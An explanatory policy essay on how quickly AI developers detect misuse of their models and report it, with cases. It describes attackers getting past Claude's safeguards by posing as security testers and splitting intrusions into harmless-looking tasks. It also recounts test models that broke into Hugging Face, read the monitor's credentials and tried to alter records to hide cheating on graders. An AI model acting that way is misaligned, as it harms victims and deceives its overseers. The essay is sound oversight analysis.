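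Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that a terrorist could get a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack from a chatbot in under 12 hours. That is a fair description of the result, but the attacker would still have to obtain materials, build or learn to use the weapon, and reach the target. Sellers, banks, relatives or the police may notice these steps, but the developer sees almost none of them unless the attacker comes back with questions. The developer therefore has roughly 12 hours to notice the planning, while harm time as a whole runs days, weeks or months longer.

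### Biological attack

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to plan it, acquire a pathogen and equipment, produce enough material and release it. The developer of a hosted model may see the planning, and suppliers may see the purchases. Production can take place in private, where perhaps only colleagues or neighbours would notice anything. Hospitals see the effects of a release only when it is too late to prevent it.

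Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a private group trying to both develop and use biological and chemical weapons. According to a 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, the cult began work on biological weapons in 1990 and tried several times to use them, including an attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, with no known deaths. Its chemical programme moved faster. The cult began work on the nerve agent sarin in 1993, killed eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13. Police had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound in late 1994, but did not raid it until 22 March 1995, two days after the subway attack.

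A trained insider could move faster than a cult starting from nothing. Insiders can skip most of the work of getting materials and learning to use them, so they may need only weeks. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist with access to a government laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

Recent studies disagree about how much AI would speed up a beginner, largely because they tested different parts of the work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that included an expert comparison. AI could therefore shorten planning considerably.

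Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, also from February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that its success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high, though the data were also consistent with no benefit.

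Neither study measured how many weeks AI would save in a real attempt. The laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025, and the models available now are considerably stronger, so its result is weak evidence about them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that new models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

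The chance to prevent a biological attack ends at release, because nobody can undo an exposure and days may pass before anyone knows of it. The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, but doctors did not diagnose the first case until 4 October. More letters followed around 9 October. Officials could still limit the harm, and they recommended a long course of preventive antibiotics for about 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores. If a disease spreads from person to person, treatment, isolation and vaccines may save most of those who would otherwise have caught it. A fast public health response can therefore keep an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe, but by then it is too late for AI oversight to prevent the attack.

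### Do physical bottlenecks set the pace?

Sceptics object that materials and practical skill, not information, determine how long an attack takes. Instructions for many weapons have been available for decades, yet most people who try to follow them fail. On this view, a chatbot that cuts planning from a month to an afternoon barely shortens a project that needs a year of laboratory work. The failures of Aum Shinrikyo and of the novices in the laboratory trial support the objection. So does a case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. ABC News reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model and failed.

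The objection is mostly right about how long biological weapons and large bombs take. But some of the delay in physical work comes from not knowing what went wrong. A failed experiment can add weeks, and a good adviser can reduce the number of failures. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), expert virologists correctly answered 22% of practical laboratory questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. A written test does not show that a novice could carry out the advice, but these scores make it hard to claim that AI cannot help with practical skills.

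A long production stage also gives governance more time to respond only if someone sees it begin. Even when someone does see a step, the attack may not be prevented. In December 2010, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish supplier, including Anders Behring Breivik. The service did not stop him in the more than seven months before July 2011, when he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns.

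The objection mostly doesn't apply to cyberattacks, since software needs no materials and an attacker can repeat a failed step in seconds. Sabotaging infrastructure takes longer, largely because attackers lack access to the equipment and knowledge of how it works. Much of what they lack is information, so AI could plausibly shorten the months that the attackers in Ukraine needed. If it does, the harm time for a catastrophic cyberattack would move closer to the hours and days of ordinary crime.

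The table gives rough estimates based on these cases and measurements. The estimates assume that an attacker who plans with AI uses a hosted model. If the attacker uses a downloaded model instead, harm time does not include the planning.

| Attack type | Estimated harm time | Visible steps, and to whom | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft or ransomware | An hour to several days | Requests to a model (developer); entry and spread (target's security staff) | Strong on speed inside networks, weak on AI's contribution |
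| Mass attack through a newly published flaw | Hours to about a week | Probing of many networks (security firms); entry (targets) | Strong on time to first exploitation, weak on catastrophic damage |
| Sabotage of infrastructure | Weeks to months, with a final stage of minutes to hours | Requests (developer); entry and exploration of the network (target, security firms) | Moderate: a few well-documented cases, from before current AI |
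| Bombing or armed attack on the grid | Days to months | Requests (developer); purchases (sellers, customs, police); preparation (relatives, neighbours) | Weak: GAO tested planning only |
| Chemical attack | About a year for a group starting from nothing | Requests (developer); purchases (suppliers); production accidents and residues (neighbours, police) | Weak: mainly one group |
| Biological attack | Months to years, perhaps weeks for a trained insider | Requests (developer); purchases (suppliers); production (colleagues, or nobody); illness after release (hospitals) | Weak: few cases, and trials of separate tasks |

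## Detecting misuse

A hosted model may refuse a suspicious request without anyone at the developer recognising what the user is planning. A refusal therefore does not mean the misuse has been detected, and the GAO test showed that the user can continue planning after one.

Companies look for misuse during a conversation, in later reviews of many conversations, and in links between accounts. They also receive tips from outside.

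### Filters during a conversation

The fastest check is a classifier, a program trained to score text for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to check users' requests and Claude's answers, before or after the answer reaches the user. A check before delivery can stop the answer but has to finish within seconds because the user is waiting, while a later check can only flag the exchange.

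Some flagged requests are only blocked, while others also lead to an investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked all requests for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project would have altered the virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Staff looked further because the work was to take place at a military institute, and they traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it.

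Checking exchanges one at a time misses misuse that is visible only across many of them. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks the personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

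Filters are also lenient in places, partly on purpose. Anthropic puts its strictest biological filters on its most capable models, and these limited a researcher working on bird flu to weaker ones. The researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models over several weeks. In two other projects, on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and research on new toxins can also lead to medicines.

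### Review across many conversations

Reviewers can find some patterns of misuse later by comparing stored conversations. Anthropic has used two methods for this. Clio groups similar conversations and describes each group, so that analysts can spot suspicious activity without reading every conversation. Hierarchical summarisation condenses individual exchanges and then condenses the resulting summaries.

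Such reviews cover far more than a filter does, but they happen later. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. A request from the first day of such a period is a month old when the review finds it, so the user has long had the answer by the time an investigator reads the flagged conversation.

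### Linked accounts and outside tips

Investigating one suspicious account often reveals others. Anthropic traced the logins of one new account to relay computers that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Claude draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Tracing links between accounts takes days or weeks, so it can stop a long project but not a task that takes an hour.

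When AI companies detect misuse, they usually ban the whole group of accounts, but the ban doesn't always last. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A ban also doesn't affect what the user does elsewhere. OpenAI found that part of a covert influence network kept operating on the social media site X after losing its ChatGPT accounts.

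Outsiders sometimes know about misuse before the developer does. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse. For example, a tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner mercenary group led to an account that was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. By then the station had been broadcasting the material daily, and detection that late would not stop an attack with a weapon.

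An AI company that also investigates break-ins has a better chance of detecting misuse early. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations and on activity on Gemini, Google's own model. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found a criminal tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. It believed the attacker had developed the tool with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says its early discovery "may have prevented that from happening". If it did, this is one of the few public cases in which early detection prevented a large attack.

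### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-documented race between an attacker and a developer, both partly succeeded. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run software, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

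The operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the humans mainly picked targets and approved the important steps. At its peak, the system sent several requests a second, far faster than people could have typed them.

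Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The pretence worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after it was detected.

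Ten days is a long time compared with the speed of the attack. In an example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness in a target, write code to exploit it and get in, and a human spent two to ten minutes approving this. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours, plus up to 20 minutes of human review. Even at the slowest of these speeds, an attacker could complete both stages more than 20 times in ten days, not counting the time spent moving through the network between them. The bans left this group much less time than that, but it could also attack several targets at once.

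A handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the group took login details and other sensitive data. Evidence suggests it also passed its access to other teams. Closing a Claude account does not remove a back door from a victim's network, so the notifications mattered as much as the bans. Claude's errors also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

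Most of the 30 targets apparently avoided a breach, though their own defences may have protected some of them. Stopping an espionage campaign after a handful of breaches is a reasonable result, but the same outcome might have been a disaster if the group had wanted to sabotage chemical plants. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers and begun work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

### How long misuse lasted in other cases

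The threat reports published in 2026 contain enough dates to estimate roughly how quickly developers act on misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The account was therefore still open about two weeks after an openly malicious request. OpenAI later banned it, and the campaign drew almost no attention.

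The longest interval is from a case of distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed an attempt to extract the private reasoning of the company's models. The earliest known activity was in the first week of July, so detection took at most about 12 weeks, and perhaps much less, since OpenAI must have found the campaign some time before announcing it. OpenAI blamed people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for parts of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Copying a model is not catastrophic misuse, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

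| Case | Known interval | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group (Anthropic) | About three weeks using one stolen access key | Attacks on other organisations, including a successful one on a French retail chain |
| Lone political hacker, spring 2026 (Anthropic) | One month on stolen keys | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Bird flu researcher, discovered May 2026 (Anthropic) | Several weeks | Help with study design and data analysis from weaker models |
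| Smear campaign, October 2025 (OpenAI) | About two weeks from refusal to the user's next known request | Campaign launched without ChatGPT |
| Extraction of private reasoning, 2026 (OpenAI) | At most about 12 weeks | Attempts to copy the models' abilities |

These intervals are only a rough guide to detection time. Investigators may notice misuse before they end it, and a stolen key can stop working because its owner replaces it. Companies publish only the cases they caught, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable ones. It may catch routine misuse faster and never catch some of the most careful attackers.

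Even so, two weeks to a month is close to the median time that intruders in corporate networks go undetected, which Mandiant put at two weeks. That would be quick enough to catch many biological projects, if the developer understood what it was seeing, but it is far too slow to stop data theft. In one breach, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

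### A million false alarms

A more sensitive filter would catch misuse earlier, but plotters are so rare that even an excellent one flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a company has a billion users and 100 of them are planning a mass attack. Its filter catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

100 × 0.99 = 99 true flags

999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false flags

Only about one flag in 10,000 is genuine. For half of the flags to be genuine, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one innocent user in ten million.

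Companies deal with this by reviewing flags in stages, using a quick check to decide which cases need a more thorough one. As an example with invented figures, suppose a second, slower model reads the full history of every flagged account, and human reviewers then spend half an hour on each account that remains. Each of these stages keeps 95% of the plotters and 1% of the innocent users.

| After this stage | Plotters still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Time taken |
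|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 99 | 1,000,000 | Seconds |
| Second model | 94 | 10,000 | Hours |
| 100 human reviewers | 89 | 100 | About six working days |

Nearly half of those on the final list are real plotters. Without the second model, the same reviewers would need 625 working days to finish. But the review adds about a week to detection time, and the process misses 11 plotters, ten of whom the first filter had flagged. Each extra stage reduces false alarms but makes the company more likely to dismiss a real plotter.

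Reviewers can reach the worst cases sooner by starting with the highest scores. A company could also suspend every account that reaches human review until someone has checked it. That would stop most of the plotters within hours, but it would also lock out about 10,000 innocent people for up to a week. This may be acceptable for a chatbot subscription, but it would be much harder to justify for a hospital that relies on the model.

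How many errors are tolerable depends on how a company responds to suspected misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Companies can evidently ban more accounts than anyone could investigate individually. A warning to the police needs much better evidence than a ban does, because a mistaken police raid can ruin someone's life, while a mistaken ban is a nuisance.

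The calculation also assumes that the stages make mistakes independently. In practice, a thriller writer or a virologist may look suspicious to both models and to the human reviewer, so more false alarms would survive than the table shows. The final judgement can also be hard. In Anthropic's biology cases, the people involved were working scientists, and after long investigations Anthropic still does not claim that they meant any harm. Some may not know what their work is for. Anthropic compares them with the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research while the programme developed biological weapons.

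### What monitoring misses

Everything so far depends on the developer having a record that shows the misuse. Work spread over many accounts may leave no such record in any one of them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the accounts because the whole operation was so large. A small group planning a single attack would need far fewer exchanges and would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

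Stolen access keys make misuse look like a legitimate customer's activity. The political hacker's traffic in the table was mixed with that of the keys' owners, so the developer saw a known customer doing somewhat more than usual. Stricter checks on new customers would not have helped, because the hacker didn't need to open an account.

Attackers can also divide their work among companies. The chikungunya platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. In such a case, Anthropic would see only the harmless part of a project, while the competitor would see the sensitive requests without the refusals that might have raised suspicion. Neither company can connect the two parts unless they share information, as Anthropic did with the affected companies after its investigation.

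Some customers have an agreement that the developer will not keep their conversations. Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reasons to want this. A filter can still act during such a conversation, but reviewers and investigators cannot read it afterwards. The chikungunya platform used a service that kept no conversations to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic concludes that providing advanced biological help safely requires keeping some data and checking who the user is. This would make misuse easier to detect but legitimate research somewhat less confidential.

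Finally, a developer cannot see how people use its model when they run it on private hardware. The user behind the smear campaign described influence operations that relied partly on locally run Chinese models, and OpenAI learned of this only because the user also asked ChatGPT to edit reports about the operations. A more careful operator would have edited the reports with a local model too.

### Surveillance of everyone

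Letting 11 plotters in 100 escape may be tolerable if most of them would fail anyway. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a far more dangerous situation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly useful or mixed ones, but one day it might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

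In that world, a few people among billions would want to destroy a city. Education, deterrence and better mental health care might reduce their number, but those who remained could still do enormous damage. Bostrom argues that if such a technology existed and nobody could withdraw it, civilisation would survive only if police could stop practically anyone before they acted. He sketches a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. This is a thought experiment, and he does not propose building the system now.

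Civil libertarians object that such a system would be a disaster in itself. People who know that someone may be watching avoid lawful protest, unpopular research and private conversation. A government that controlled the tags could use them against its opponents, who would have nowhere private to organise. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian government that held power indefinitely would be a global catastrophe. On this view, total surveillance replaces one catastrophic risk with another that may be harder to reverse.

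Bostrom accepts that the danger is real, even if a government only builds the system and promises not to switch it on. He suggests that technical and legal safeguards could reduce it, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system and showing officials only the information they need. Automated analysis might also intrude on privacy less than human eavesdroppers would, because nobody would have to look at most of the recordings. These safeguards are reasonable answers to misuse by a single official or agency, but they are much weaker against a government that controls all the supposedly independent bodies or changes the rules after the cameras are in place.

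The argument is sound for the world Bostrom describes, but AI misuse today is far from what he describes. He means harms on the scale of killing 15% of the world's population, more than a billion people today, whereas California's threshold for a catastrophe is about 50 deaths or serious injuries. Most known routes to mass harm still require materials, access or skill. Governments can monitor some of these, such as dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that handle them, without monitoring everyone.

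Total surveillance would still produce false alarms. It would link activity across accounts and companies, but the software would have to distinguish someone planning an attack from a novelist writing about one. Applied to eight billion people, the filter in the example would wrongly flag about eight million each time it ran.

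## Reporting the warning to someone who can act

A developer that recognises misuse can close the user's account itself. But a ban doesn't remove chemicals from a garage or an intruder from a power company's network. For that, someone has to tell the police, a security agency or the target, and reporting time includes any delay until they know. The reviewer who noticed the misuse may first have to reach a manager who can authorise the call.

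### What the law requires

Several governments set deadlines for reporting serious AI or computer incidents. The table compares them with the rules for American nuclear plants, a benchmark for how fast reporting can be.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Does misuse by a user count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In practice, only after harm |
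| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | In practice, only after harm |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | A serious incident; the act gives no number of days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, once the model has directly or indirectly led to serious harm |
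| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | As above | As above |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules (since November 2025) | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The operator has an incident that it rates as relatively serious or worse | Sector regulator and police; for most other operators, the provincial cyberspace office | An attack on the operator's own network does; a request for help attacking someone else does not |
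| US nuclear plants (2011 emergency rules) | 15 minutes to declare an emergency, then 15 to tell state and local authorities; the federal regulator within an hour of the declaration | Plant operators have readings that cross a set threshold | State and local authorities, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No AI involved, but an armed attack on the plant counts |

The American state laws cover the least misuse. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's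 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of these descriptions fits a user whom the developer catches planning an attack. Even the 24-hour deadline seems not to apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and a plan that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. The laws therefore do not require a developer to report misuse while the harm could still be prevented. A company can choose to warn the police, but these laws would not fine it for failing to do so.

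The European rules have a much lower threshold. A single death is enough to require a report, and companies that sign the code must report even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved. But these rules also apply mainly after harm has occurred. China's deadlines for companies are by far the shortest here, but its rules concern damage to the operator's own systems and data. Under these rules, a Chinese AI company would have to report a serious break-in at its own data centre within hours, but not a user who was planning to break into someone else's.

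### When the clock starts

Every AI deadline in the table starts only once the company knows something, so none of them limits detection time. Suppose a user begins planning an attack on day 0, a filter flags the account on day 14, investigators reach a conclusion on day 24, and the law treats this as a reportable incident. California's report would be due on day 39 if "discovering" the incident means reaching the conclusion, or on day 29 if the flag is enough. Under the RAISE Act's deadlines, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the report would be due on day 17 if the flagged messages already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and on day 27 otherwise.

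New York's wording is better because a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. But the deadline would still come later for a company that monitors its users poorly, and a company that never monitored them would never have to report. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, which neither state law spells out for misuse by users.

The nuclear rules partly avoid this problem. Their first 15-minute limit starts when the readings are available to the operators, so time spent interpreting them counts toward it. This works because engineers agree on the thresholds beforehand and a plant rarely crosses one. An AI company could not start a deadline at every flag, since the filter in the earlier example produced a million false ones. It could start one at a few rarer events, such as evidence that someone has copied a model's weights, or a reviewer's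 first judgement that a user is probably planning a mass attack.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a timed case

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. It was an accident, not misuse, since nobody told the models to attack the company. But it is one of the few AI incidents for which outsiders know the timing to the minute, and responders had to detect, report and stop it much as they would a deliberate attack.

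The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The 9 July date and the date the attack ended come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Models in training begin leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI server |
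| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI takes the server offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 9 July | First action against Hugging Face |
| 11 July | The models get into Hugging Face's production systems |
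| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their network access; the last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert at 12:03 leads staff to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
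| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first, but accounts differ on when. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Both would be true if an automatic signal appeared on Saturday and nobody acted on it until Monday. The company did later change its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

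OpenAI made the connection 11 days after the first action against Hugging Face and a week after the attack had ended, so its warning could help with the clean-up but could not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's monitoring was not enough to establish the link, which the two companies found only by comparing evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the models had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

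The longest delay was inside OpenAI. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, but according to the company, the leaders who dealt with the 5 July incident about six weeks later still did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the technical report's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI is now writing rules on which signals staff must pass on and who may order a pause.

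Even a fast internal response left the models time to do damage. On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the models began reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had looked into the incident or fixed it. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew and when therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

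### Why nobody had to report it

No state law clearly required OpenAI to report the intrusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, only the clause on deceptive models could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, but that the incident probably did not show materially greater catastrophic risk. They could not be sure about the deception because nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI disclosed that some models had tried to erase or alter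 their records to conceal their cheating. It said these attempts were aimed mostly at the automated graders and did not change the logs its monitors see.

That sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that the law makes companies report only after establishing facts that a report is supposed to bring out. If the law had applied and the reporting period had started on 20 July, the report to New York would have been due on 23 July and the report to California on 4 August, still three weeks before OpenAI published the evidence about deception. OpenAI made its voluntary announcement on 21 July, before both deadlines.

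Starting the reporting deadline from a different event would have mattered more than shortening it. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of the alert on 27 June, its report would have been due by 30 June, nine days before the first action against Hugging Face. An official who read that report might have asked why the test was still running. But on-call staff had seen the same evidence and thought it harmless, so an official with less technical knowledge could easily have agreed with them.

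### Tumbler Ridge

The clearest case of a warning that never reached the police came before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. An 18-year-old killed eight people there on 10 February 2026, according to Ali in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The attack was far below the Californian threshold for a catastrophe, but OpenAI had to decide whether to report the warning, as it would before a larger attack.

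OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required for a referral. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

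*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to call the police, but company leaders decided against it. If the reports are accurate, detection worked and the warning reached people who could act on it, but they chose not to pass it on.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. A referral in June would at least have given the police a name to look into. They might still have failed to prevent the shooting, just as the Norwegian security service failed to act on the customs list that included Breivik.

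OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier, to cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, method or time. Specialists in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June account to the police. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement, which should save time finding the right office. DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

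Canadian officials want more than voluntary changes. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026). The Canadian Press reported in October that the province's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case and that the company was challenging the order.

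### How certain a company should be

Requiring that violence be imminent makes some sense for a threat against a person, because people say many violent things they never act on, but it works badly for slow attacks. A biological project may take months, and by the time release is imminent, most of the time for preventing harm has passed. A better threshold would also consider how many people could die, so that a company would report a probable attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen long before the attacker was ready to use it.

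Early evidence is weak, as in Anthropic's biology cases, and many users who alarm a reviewer will turn out to be harmless. According to Edelson's article, OpenAI is concerned that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Someone who fears a police visit may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help, or switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

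Sending more reports can delay the response. In the earlier example of staged review, a company could refer everyone its second model had flagged, giving the police about 10,100 names within hours, 94 of them plotters. Or it could wait about six working days for human reviewers and then refer 189 names, 89 of them plotters. Suppose the police can check 200 names a day and take them in random order. They would finish the short list in a day, but the long list would take 50 days, and the average plotter on it would wait 25. Skipping human review would therefore save six working days at the company but add more than three weeks to the average wait at the police. The police could shorten that wait by starting with the most alarming cases, but then they would be doing the company's review with less information.

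Banking gives some idea of what happens when companies report too freely. American banks must report suspicious transactions and face penalties for missing them, so they have good reason to report anything doubtful. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on roughly 4% of its reports. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because the institute represents banks, which would like to file fewer of them, and the police can use a report without contacting the bank that sent it. Even so, an AI law that punished every missed warning would probably lead AI companies to report too much as well. If Anthropic referred just 1% of the nearly 8,000 accounts it bans each day, and each case took 20 hours to investigate, the police would need about 200 full-time investigators for one company's reports.

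### Who reads the reports

Reporting time ends only when the report reaches someone who can act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order a company to stop anything, so it would have to pass on an urgent warning. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports but sets no deadline. The office may then forward them to the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but does not have to. New York's office will have similar discretion.

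The 24-hour report is better in this respect, because it goes directly to an authority suited to the incident. But the company must work out which authority that is, perhaps at night. For a threat to a water utility, it might be the local police, the FBI, CISA or the utility itself. Agreeing on contacts beforehand, as OpenAI has promised to do in Canada, would take little effort and could save hours.

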